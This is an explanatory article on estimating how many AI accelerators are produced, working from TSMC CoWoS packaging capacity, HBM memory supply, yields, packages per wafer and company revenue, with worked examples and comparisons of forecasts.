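# Estimating AI accelerator production from packaging and memory supply data

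## What is inside an AI accelerator, and why count its parts?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia sells the most of them. AMD competes with it directly, Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium), and Huawei's Ascend line leads among Chinese accelerators. The number of accelerators made each year limits how much computing power AI developers can add, so forecasters and the officials who write export controls want to know it. Manufacturers seldom publish this number, so analysts estimate it. One of the main ways is to count the scarce inputs that accelerators need, chiefly advanced packaging capacity and stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

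### The parts of one accelerator

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's AI computing power, points out that people use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon or the complete device that a customer buys. The single piece of silicon is called a die. Factories make many dies at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cut them apart. The complete device is called a package. One accelerator is one package, however many dies it contains.

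Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, joins two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Blackwell has two logic dies because the lithography machines that print circuits can't make a single die larger than about 26 by 33 mm, or roughly 850 mm². The logic die in the H100, an earlier Nvidia flagship, was already 814 mm², according to SemiAnalysis's *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). A designer who wants much more arithmetic in one package has to put dies side by side.

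A stack of HBM is a column of DRAM dies, the memory that ordinary computers use as working memory, on top of a base die that controls them. Vertical wires run through the silicon to connect the layers. In 2023 a stack typically had eight memory layers, with twelve-layer stacks on the way, and its connection was 1,024 bits wide, 16 times the width of an ordinary DDR5 module's. The B200 has eight stacks of 24 GB each, for a total of 192 GB, and the B300 has eight stacks of 36 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. The H100's package has six positions for memory, but the standard 80 GB version has working stacks in only five of them and a blank piece of silicon in the sixth for structural support, so counting positions would overstate its use of HBM by a fifth.

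The logic dies and the HBM memory stacks need thousands of short connections to one another, far more than a circuit board could provide. They sit on an interposer, a thin layer, usually of silicon, that wires them together. The interposer sits on a package substrate, which connects the assembly to the circuit board. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates the logic dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, also joins the parts, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It attaches chips to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer into pieces, and attaches the pieces to substrates. This is why the industry quotes packaging capacity in wafers per month.

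### From wafer to sale

An accelerator's logic and memory are made separately, then combined in CoWoS packaging. TSMC makes the logic wafers, which then take one to four weeks to test and cut. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM wafers, cut them and stack the dies to form HBM. Packaging cannot begin until the HBM arrives. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about another eight weeks, after which the accelerator is ready to sell.

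In its model of chip components, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before an accelerator is sold, and that HBM and packaging capacity are used about eight weeks before the sale. The plausible ranges are wide, at 8 to 14 weeks for logic and 6 to 10 for packaging. Epoch AI's FAQ for the same dataset gives 12 weeks for logic instead of ten, which suggests that outsiders know these times only roughly.

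Manufacturers can also stockpile parts before assembling them. In 2023 TSMC had idle capacity on the relevant production lines, and Nvidia ordered far more H100 wafers than anyone could yet package. TSMC stored the nearly finished wafers in what the industry calls a die bank. The number of logic wafers produced at that time was therefore a poor guide to how many H100s would soon reach customers.

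Some parts fail during manufacturing. Yield is the share of dies, stacks or packages that work after a manufacturing step. Epoch AI estimates the yield of logic dies on advanced processes at 50 to 85%, with lower yields for larger dies because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. The mature version of CoWoS has a yield of 95 to 99%, but a failure at that stage wastes more because the package already contains working parts. Each ruined Blackwell package wastes two working logic dies and eight working stacks of memory.

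### What the companies publish

Nvidia reported $89.0 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. The company now divides that into $48.7 billion from hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $40.3 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, according to *营收翻倍、数据中心暴涨117%，英伟达还能狂奔多久？* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News article. Converting either figure to a number of chips requires knowing which products each group bought and at what price. Nvidia also gave its guidance on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in dollars. It expected $20 billion of sales in its third quarter, about a fifth of data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

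Other designers disclose less. AMD reports its Instinct accelerators together with its server processors, and Google gives no volumes for its TPUs. Among the suppliers, TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the available figures come from industry analysts. The memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately from their other memory revenue.

Some companies do disclose figures, and estimators rely heavily on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 production, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Amazon said in February 2026 that over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Cambricon, a Chinese designer, gives exact numbers in its 2025 annual report: 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. Even these numbers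 need adjusting, because they cover all its product lines, including small chips unrelated to data centers.

Huang's numbers need particular care because he sometimes counts dies rather than packages. In late 2025 he put total shipments outside China at four million Hoppers (the H100's generation) and six million Blackwells. The small print on his slide showed that he was counting each of Blackwell's two logic dies as a GPU, so Epoch AI reads the six million as three million packages. He had also counted dies that March. Misra (2025), in *Nvidia to invest billions in US chip production over four years*, a Reuters story, reported that four big cloud firms had ordered 3.6 million Blackwell chips. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) adds that these were 1.8 million packages containing 3.6 million dies. The same four firms had bought 1.3 million Hoppers, with one logic die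 each, in 2024. Their purchases had therefore risen by about 40% in packages within a few months, although comparing 3.6 million with 1.3 million makes them appear to have nearly tripled. Huang's forecast of four to five million for 2025 probably did mean packages, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million that year.

### The smallest-input rule

A packaging line can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows. Written out:

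finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- good logic dies ÷ dies per package
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer

"Good" logic dies are those that have passed their tests, so the first line already accounts for logic wafer yield. Packages per wafer is the number of accelerator-sized interposers that fit on one packaging wafer. Packaging yield is not part of the comparison because a failed package uses up all three inputs. The binding input is the one that gives the smallest number.

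Take an invented accelerator with Blackwell's recipe of two dies and eight stacks, and suppose that in some month its maker has the following.

| Part | Supply | Needed per package | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 10 wafers × 60 dies × 70% yield = 420 good dies | 2 | 210 packages |
| HBM | 1,440 stacks | 8 | 180 packages |
| Packaging | 20 wafers × 10 packages per wafer | 1 space | 200 packages |

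Memory limits output, since the maker has only enough to start 180 packages. With a packaging yield of 95%, it finishes 171. The nine failures destroy 18 good dies and 72 good stacks. Another 60 good dies go into the die bank, and capacity for two packaging wafers goes unused. If TSMC offered twice as much packaging, output would stay at 171. An extra 160 stacks of memory would raise output to 190, the most the current packaging capacity allows.

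Several products usually draw on the same supply, so an analyst has to estimate how much of it each one gets before applying the rule. Products also need different amounts of each component. A B300, for example, uses 3.6 times as many gigabytes of HBM as an H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, chip counts alone therefore do not show which part of the supply chain is limiting production. Stocks from earlier months can temporarily relieve a shortage. A designer can also switch components, as Huawei seems to have done by using a slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM in one version of its Ascend 950.

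The three inputs are not equally informative about accelerator production, although the rule treats them alike. TSMC's most advanced logic wafers are also used for phones and many other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American accelerator designers used only about 10% of these wafers in 2025, compared with about 87% of CoWoS capacity and about 90% of the world's HBM by value. An analyst can therefore infer a lot about accelerator production from total HBM output, but very little from total logic wafer output.

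### Forward and backward

Counting forward means applying the rule to a supply of parts to estimate the number of chips. In February 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocations of CoWoS wafers to forecast about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for the year. Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million chips, and Epoch AI assigns about 1.1 million of them to 2025, in line with the forecast.

Counting backward starts with a company's revenue from accelerators. The analyst divides that revenue by an average price to get the number of chips sold, then multiplies by the number of parts in each chip. Adding the parts lost in failed packages gives an estimate of how many parts the company used. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and AMD work this way.

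Comparing the two methods can reveal errors in either. Suppose the invented maker above reports $5.13 million of revenue and an analyst believes that its accelerators sell for $30,000. That implies 171 sold, 180 packages started and 1,440 stacks of HBM. If the memory suppliers can have delivered only 1,200 stacks, enough for about 142 finished accelerators, at least one assumption is wrong. Perhaps the true price is nearer $36,000, or perhaps the maker had memory in stock. The comparison alone can't show which, and it is only as accurate as the assumed recipe and yield, which are used to convert chips to parts and parts to chips.

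A forward count from packaging includes an accelerator when it enters the packaging line, while a count from revenue includes it when it is sold, about two months later. Unfinished products may also have used only some of their inputs. Epoch AI gives the example of Blackwells in progress at the end of September 2025, which had used logic wafers but not yet any HBM or packaging. When production is growing fast, a one-quarter difference in timing can look like a disagreement about volume.

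### Chips and compute

A number of chips is not yet a quantity of computing power, because accelerators differ so much in speed. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ those of an H100)

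The operations are "dense", meaning the speed does not rely on skipping zeros in the data. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100e.

The conversion can change a comparison completely. For 2026 Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia and 1.5 million from Huawei, which makes Huawei look about a quarter of Nvidia's size. In compute, Nvidia's chips come to 23 million H100e and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4% as much. (For this comparison Epoch AI used total processing power, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The two versions usually give similar ratios, since a chip that works with half as many bits typically runs about twice as fast.)

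H100e still measures only a chip's arithmetic speed on paper. It leaves out memory, networking and software, any of which can hold a chip well below its peak speed or make it more useful than its arithmetic speed suggests. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip with the faster memory, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but moves data in and out of memory at a comparable rate, so H100e understates its value for work limited mostly by memory speed. H100e overstates the performance of Huawei's older Ascend 910C, which has about 80% of an H100's processing power on paper. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed only 60% as well as an H100.

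## How does packaging capacity become a number of accelerators?

Four numbers turn packaging capacity into a count of accelerators:

accelerators = wafers packaged in the year × one customer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

For Nvidia in 2025 the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers in 2025 | 53,750 a month on average | 645,000 wafers |
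| Nvidia's share | 58.5% | 377,000 wafers |
| Packages per wafer | 14 | 5.3 million packages started |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 5.0 million accelerators |

The average capacity comes from year-end benchmarks that Epoch AI uses, and the share is Epoch AI's own estimate. The figure of 14 packages per wafer is for a Blackwell-sized package and comes from the geometry below. The yield is a conservative round number.

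The number of accelerators depends heavily on the product. If Nvidia had packaged only H100-size chips, which fit about 25 to a wafer, the same wafers would have produced 9 million accelerators. Nvidia made both sizes in 2025, so its output should lie between the two totals. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only 4.5 million. Part of the gap is unsold stock, since Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of the year. Another part is what TSMC packaged in November and December, most of which went on sale in 2026.

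The example can't confirm the sales estimate, though, because Epoch AI worked out Nvidia's share of packaging capacity from sales. An independent estimate based on capacity needs another source for that share, usually a broker's report on how TSMC has divided its capacity among customers.

### Fitting packages on a wafer

TSMC doesn't publish the number of packages per wafer, so Epoch AI estimates it from each accelerator's layout. It allows about 11 × 11 mm for each HBM stack, works out the size of the interposer, and calculates how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. Anyone can repeat the calculation by assuming 1 mm between neighbouring parts, a 1 mm border around them, and an unusable outer 3 mm of the wafer, which leaves a circle 294 mm across.

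The H100's 814 mm² die measures roughly 26 × 31 mm. With three HBM positions on each side, the interposer is 52 mm wide (26 mm of logic, 22 mm of memory, 4 mm of gaps and borders) and 37 mm high (33 mm of memory, 4 mm of gaps and borders). For Blackwell, suppose two dies of the maximum size, 26 × 33 mm, sit one above the other with four stacks down each side. The interposer would then be 59 mm wide and 55 mm high.

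An interposer counts only if all four corners lie inside the circle. The interposers must also line up in a grid so that a saw can separate them with straight cuts. The best grid for the H100 has rows of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 interposers, or 25 in all. The best grid for Blackwell has rows of 4, 4, 4 and 2, or 14 in all.

| | H100-size | Blackwell-size |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer | 52 × 37 mm | 59 × 55 mm |
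| Interposer area | 1,924 mm² | 3,245 mm² |
| Usable wafer area ÷ interposer area | 35.3 | 20.9 |
| Gross-die formula | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Count on a grid | 25 | 14 |
| Count on a grid, with no gaps or borders | 31 | 16 |

The last row shows how much the spacing matters. In theory, a 32nd H100 interposer would also fit, but with less than a hundredth of a millimetre to spare. Outsiders don't know the exact spacing, so the result is best given as a range of 25 to 31 packages per wafer for an H100 and 14 to 16 for a Blackwell.

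The gross-die formula in the table is the shortcut that engineers normally use to estimate dies per wafer:

N ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one piece. The first term divides the usable area of the wafer by the area of one piece, and the second subtracts an allowance for pieces that the edge cuts off. The formula works well for hundreds of small dies because the losses around the edge average out, but they don't when there are four or five pieces across the wafer. For Blackwell, the allowance is more than half of the first term, and the formula gives a third fewer packages than fit. Dividing the areas without the allowance gives 50% more than fit.

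The formula includes only area, but the true count also depends on shape and changes in jumps. Nine square interposers 69 mm on a side fit in three rows of three. At 70 mm, the corners of that block no longer fit inside the circle, and the best grid holds eight. Increasing the side by 1.4% therefore reduces output by 11%.

Brokers' forecasts offer a rough check. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and to ship 5.4 million chips, 2.4 million of them from the Rubin generation, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). That is only about nine chips per wafer, but the wafers also had to supply Nvidia's Vera processor, which is not an accelerator, and Rubin uses more wafer area than Blackwell. The ratio is an average across one customer's products in one year, and it is safest to use it only with wafer figures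 from the same broker.

### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

The move from H100-size to Blackwell-size packages cuts the output of 10,000 packaging wafers from 250,000 accelerators to 140,000. Before Blackwell was on sale, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) predicted that CoWoS would stay in short supply even as TSMC added lines, because fewer of the larger interposers fit on each wafer. TSMC's monthly capacity nearly doubled during 2025. For a customer that moved entirely from Hopper to Blackwell, that growth would have raised the number of packages by only about 5%, though each package would have carried twice as many logic dies.

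Interposer size also limits which version of CoWoS a designer can use. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. The usual unit of interposer size is the reticle, the 26 × 33 mm area that fits in one exposure. TSMC can join several exposures into one interposer, and its *CoWoS®* page gives a limit of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm², for CoWoS-S. Blackwell's two dies and eight memory stacks would cover almost exactly that area even with no gaps between them.

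The silicon sheet is only about 100 microns thick, and Patel and colleagues explained in 2023 that it may crack or peel as it gets larger. CoWoS-L replaces most of the sheet with an organic layer and keeps silicon only in small bridges, where neighbouring dies need the densest wiring. SemiAnalysis expected the first Blackwell to be the first major high-volume product to use CoWoS-L. TechInsights examined a chip taken from a B200 server and confirmed that the B200 uses CoWoS-L in *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

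Interposers are still growing, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC is now mass-producing CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles, according to Li (2026), in *Chips*. A square interposer of that size would be 69 mm on a side, and nine would fit on a 300 mm wafer. By 2029 TSMC expects to make packages of 14 reticles and more, with up to 24 memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A 14-reticle square is about 110 mm on a side, so a grid on the same wafer has room for only two.

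Such shapes fit poorly on round wafers. 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, says only about 45% of the wafer is used. That looks low for today's sizes, since nine square 5.5-reticle interposers cover 60% of a wafer, and the H100 and Blackwell layouts above cover 64 to 68%. An awkward shape or wide margins could reduce the share to 45%.

TSMC plans to solve this by packaging on square panels instead, in a process called CoPoS. The first panels will be 310 × 310 mm. Each can hold sixteen square 5.5-reticle interposers, which cover nearly 80% of its area. Pilot production should begin in mid-2027, with full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Wafers per month will then measure only part of TSMC's packaging capacity, so analysts will need a second conversion for panels.

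### Packaging yield

Yield is the least troublesome number in the calculation. Epoch AI's yield figure of 95 to 99% for mature CoWoS applies to CoWoS-S, the process its model uses for Hopper, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators. CoWoS-L yields started lower, but by late 2024 a change to one of the masks, the patterns used in lithography, had fixed the main problem. Yields improved through 2025, but Epoch AI still puts them below CoWoS-S yields because the process is newer and more complex.

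More recent figures are higher. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports on TSMC's May technology forum in Taiwan, and 黃 gives TSMC's figure for 5.5-reticle packages as 98 to 99%. TSMC has an interest in quoting a good yield, but the difference between 95% and 99% changes the number of accelerators by only 4%. A mistaken count of packages per wafer can easily cause an error ten times as large.

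### From a monthly rate to a year's wafers

For TSMC's CoWoS capacity, Epoch AI uses these year-end figures from industry analysts.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

These figures are exit rates, meaning capacity at the end of each year. Using the middle of each range, TSMC's capacity grew from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. If it grew steadily, the average was 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers for the year. Multiplying the 2025 exit rate by twelve gives 840,000, which is 30% too many, while using the starting rate gives 450,000, which is 30% too few.

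The error is larger when capacity grows faster. If capacity doubles steadily over a year, the exit-rate total is a third too high. This mistake is easy to find in published estimates. For example, 黃 converts 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 into an annual output of 1.44 million, but a steady climb from 70,000 to 120,000 a month over the year would give 1.14 million.

Steady growth is also an assumption, though a better one. Using the low and high ends of the ranges instead of the middle gives between 600,000 and 690,000 wafers for 2025. The timing of growth within the year matters more. If TSMC had added no capacity until July and then climbed to the same 70,000 wafers a month, it could have processed about 548,000 wafers that year, 15% fewer than with steady growth.

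To compare wafers with sales, an analyst also has to move the window back by about eight weeks, the time between packaging and sale. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI did this for 2025 and got 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The window then starts in November 2024, when capacity was lower.

### Why published capacities disagree

Two reports of CoWoS capacity can differ by half and both be right if one covers the whole industry and the other only TSMC. In June 2026, TrendForce passed on an estimate that total industry capacity could approach 200,000 wafers a month in 2026, combining 120,000 to 140,000 at TSMC with 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at outside packaging companies. A month later, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gave the same 200,000 figure for TSMC alone in 2027.

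Capacity figures often lack a month as well. "Capacity in 2026" might mean capacity in January, in December or on average, and growth is so fast that December's capacity can be almost twice January's. Arithmetic can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. TrendForce also reported investors' projections that TSMC's capacity would reach "about 1.3 million units" in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. A steady climb from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month gives 1.2 million for 2026, and a further climb to 200,000 a month gives just under 2 million for 2027. The projections are therefore probably annual totals that account for growth during each year.

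Capacity can also mean floor space, installed machines or actual use. When TSMC opened a large packaging plant at Zhunan in 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that it had clean-room space for as many as 1 million wafers a year across all of TSMC's advanced packaging processes, though the plant was far from fully equipped. TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of that year was at most 16,000 wafers a month, or fewer than 200,000 a year.

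Installed packaging capacity may be idle or the wrong kind. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-S inventory was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained tight because of Blackwell. Spare CoWoS-S capacity is little help to a customer whose packages are too big for it. Packaging output also depends on the supply of logic wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argued in March that TSMC would not build more CoWoS capacity than its supply of advanced logic wafers could fill.

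The gap between installed and used capacity is probably small for 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" at the company's July earnings conference. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that in October TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20%, which would be unlikely if many of its lines were idle.

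Even when CoWoS capacity is fully used, not all of the wafers become accelerators. Some carry networking chips, and a growing number carry ordinary processors. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 because AI agents need more processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). An analyst who multiplied AMD's whole allocation by the number of Instinct packages per wafer would count those processors as accelerators.

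### How the forecasts moved

In 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a supply-chain forecast that TSMC would reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, but TSMC reached only about 70,000.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 erred in the other direction. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, projected 88,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 90,000 to 93,000, according to Zhitong Finance's *The AI supply chain is being dismantled again* (2025). The bank later raised its forecast from 100,000 to between 120,000 and 130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. The article attributed this increase to TSMC's decision to make more 3 nm logic wafers, which would need packaging.

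By the summer of 2026, most figures were between 120,000 and 140,000. The broker Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, citing demand for server processors, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Equipment makers said TSMC had planned 110,000 for the end of the year but would pass 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), published in September, also gives 130,000.

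These reports are less independent than they look. 东方财富网 reposted a DIGITIMES story, AsiaAI.FYI summarized TechNews, and TrendForce's June article relied on a Taiwanese newspaper. Several outlets repeat the 130,000 figure, but it may come from only one or two conversations with suppliers. Still, the revisions are all in the same direction, and 130,000 is the best single figure for the end of 2026.

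That makes Epoch AI's range of 90,000 to 110,000 out of date. Its midpoint implies about 1.02 million TSMC wafers for 2026, while a climb to 130,000 implies 1.2 million, so an estimate based on the midpoint would be 15% too low.

Estimates for 2027 are further apart:

- 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, from a Morgan Stanley report summarized in Longport's *Morgan Stanley*.
- About 200,000, which equipment makers described as TSMC's target and a minimum.
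- 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year, from the optimists in the same story.

AsiaAI.FYI also gives 260,000, but for 2028. The forecasts differ less in annual totals than in exit rates because they all start from the same capacity at the end of 2026. If that capacity was 130,000 wafers a month, ending 2027 at 165,000 gives 1.77 million wafers for the year, and ending it at 250,000 gives 2.28 million. The higher exit rate is about 50% above the lower one, but its annual total is only 29% higher.

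TSMC itself has given only a growth rate. According to TrendForce, it forecast in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. That is about a nineteenfold increase in five years. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, it must have been around 10,600 in 2022, which fits the 13,000 to 16,000 that analysts reported for the end of 2023.

All the 2027 figures are still plans. In July 2026 TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment suppliers, and the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. Machines ordered in the second half of 2027 would mostly arrive too late to package anything that year.

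### Accelerators packaged outside TSMC

In 2023 an analyst could treat TSMC's CoWoS output as nearly the whole supply of advanced accelerators. Intel, Samsung and the packaging company ASE had competing processes, but CoWoS was the only one in high-volume use. Years of shortage have since pushed customers to look for alternatives.

Some of them have found other companies to do CoWoS-type work. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia went to Amkor, an American packaging company, to package H200s intended for China. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) attributes much of ASE's growth to work that TSMC has no room for. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley expected this outside capacity to be 12,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. The June 2026 estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 is more than four times as high, although the two estimates may define outside capacity differently.

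In spring 2026 Morgan Stanley put Trainium's CoWoS bookings for the year at 100,000 wafers, with 70,000 at TSMC and 30,000 at ASE. Counting only the TSMC wafers would underestimate production of Amazon's Trainium by 30%.

Adding the outside capacity to TSMC's counts the same accelerators twice if the outside company only mounts the pieces on substrates for packages that TSMC started.

Intel's EMIB is harder to account for because it embeds small silicon bridges directly in the package substrate and needs no interposer. Accelerators built this way use no CoWoS wafers, so no adjustment to CoWoS capacity will include them. Counting them requires a separate estimate of EMIB output, in a unit other than wafers per month. Chiam and colleagues report that both Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting EMIB to different degrees, so a customer's CoWoS allocation could fall while its accelerator production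 rises.

黃 thinks most of the reported switching is a gesture by customers who want to spread their risk, and that testing a new supplier and moving volume production there takes two to three years. But a more recent forecast, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (November 2026), implies that the change is already substantial. It projects that 26 million high-end cloud accelerators will ship in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC packages. The other 14.2% is about 3.7 million accelerators, so a correct count of TSMC's output would have to be raised by 17% to cover the whole market.

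The same forecast can be used to test the conversion. TSMC's share is 22.3 million accelerators. If capacity climbs to 200,000 wafers a month, it would provide about 2 million wafers over the year, which works out to about 11 accelerators per wafer. That is between the 14 for a Blackwell-size package and the nine for a 5.5-reticle package. It is a reasonable average for a year in which designers are moving to larger packages, though smaller chips such as TPUs would raise it and other processors that use CoWoS wafers would lower it.

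## How do memory shipments become a number of accelerators?

Analysts measure the supply of high-bandwidth memory in DRAM wafers, stacks, gigabytes or dollars. A stack count would be the easiest to convert into a number of accelerators because packaging lines use stacks, but memory makers rarely publish one. They disclose mostly dollar figures, while outside analysts estimate wafers and forecast growth in bits.

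| Supply measured in | Also needed to count accelerators |
|---|---|
| Wafers | dies per wafer, die yield, dies per stack, stacking yield, stacks per accelerator |
| Stacks | stacks per accelerator |
| Gigabytes | gigabytes per accelerator |
| Dollars | price per gigabyte, gigabytes per accelerator |

All four conversions also need the packaging yield.

Memory makers rate a single die in gigabits (Gb) and a stack of dies in gigabytes (GB), and 8 Gb make 1 GB. Micron's 24 GB stack, for example, contains eight 24 Gb dies, according to AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*. Twelve such dies make a 36 GB stack. The B200 has eight 24 GB stacks and the B300 has eight 36 GB stacks, so 8 million stacks of the matching size are enough for a million of either accelerator. However, 192 million GB of memory would supply a million B200s but only 667,000 B300s.

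### From wafers to stacks

The conversion from wafers is:

stacks per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that SK Hynix's HBM3, the memory generation in the H100, stores 0.16 Gb per mm². A 16 Gb die therefore takes up about 100 mm², small enough for the gross-die formula.

| Step | Value | Result per wafer |
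|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 100 mm² each | 614 dies |
| Die yield | 80% | 491 good dies |
| Dies per stack | 8 | enough for 61 stacks |
| Stacking yield | 92% | 57 stacks of 16 GB |
| Stacks per H100 | 5 | memory for 11 H100s |

The stacking yield of 92% comes from assuming that each of the eight joints in a stack succeeds 99% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). Twelve joints would give 89%, though Patel and colleagues put the twelve-layer figure at 87%. They also warn that the formula is too simple, because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack can add up and ruin a tall one.

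The die yield is harder to determine. In 2024 an SK Hynix executive said that HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, had almost reached its target yield of 80%. Outsiders had guessed 60 to 70%, according to TweakTown. At a 65% die yield, the wafer above would give 46 stacks instead of 57. It is also often unclear whether a published yield refers to single dies or finished stacks. If the 80% already includes stacking losses, the wafer would give 61 stacks.

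A "wafer" of HBM capacity can also refer specifically to a DRAM wafer that can go through the tools for making the vertical wires. The industry now quotes capacity this way because those tools are the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. The top die in a stack doesn't need vertical wires, so an eight-layer stack uses only seven dies from this capacity. An analyst who divides the number of dies by eight will undercount the stacks by an eighth.

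Total DRAM capacity is an even worse guide. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18% of the three big memory makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but supplied only 8% of their DRAM bits. It expects 22% of wafers and 9% of bits at the end of 2026. These figures imply that an HBM wafer produces 35 to 40% as many bits as a non-HBM DRAM wafer. Lower density explains much of the gap, since SK Hynix's HBM3 holds about half as many bits per mm² as one of its ordinary DDR4 dies. Lower yields probably explain most of the rest.

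Wafer counts also need a longer timing correction than packaging counts. Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an accelerator. In its model of Huawei, applying this lag and treating capacity figures as exit rates together reduce the 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

### From one supplier's revenue to the world market

For the world's HBM supply, Epoch AI works in dollars. It takes one supplier's HBM revenue and scales it up:

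world HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of the HBM market

In the third quarter of 2025, for example, SK Hynix had $13.7 billion of DRAM revenue, and HBM made up 40% of it, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2025), so its HBM revenue was $5.5 billion. Counterpoint estimated that Samsung had 22% of HBM sales that quarter, according to Wccftech. Counterpoint Research put the previous quarter's shares at 62% for SK Hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. If Micron stayed at 21%, SK Hynix had 57%, and the world market was $5.5 billion ÷ 0.57 = $9.6 billion.

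Total HBM revenue can also be estimated from Micron's, which reached nearly $2 billion in the fiscal quarter from June to August 2025. Dividing that by Micron's 21% market share gives about $9.5 billion, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both calculations use Counterpoint's shares. The 40% in the SK Hynix calculation also comes from Counterpoint, so the division may mostly recover Counterpoint's estimate of the market. The shares also change quickly. Using SK Hynix's 62% share from the previous quarter would have given $8.8 billion.

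The share has to be a share of revenue, not of bits. HBM was only about 20% of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in the same quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily, so it sold for about 2.7 times as much per bit as the company's other DRAM. Suppliers also charge different prices. TrendForce reports that Samsung priced its twelve-layer HBM3E about 30% below SK Hynix's, so Samsung's share of bits would overstate its share of revenue.

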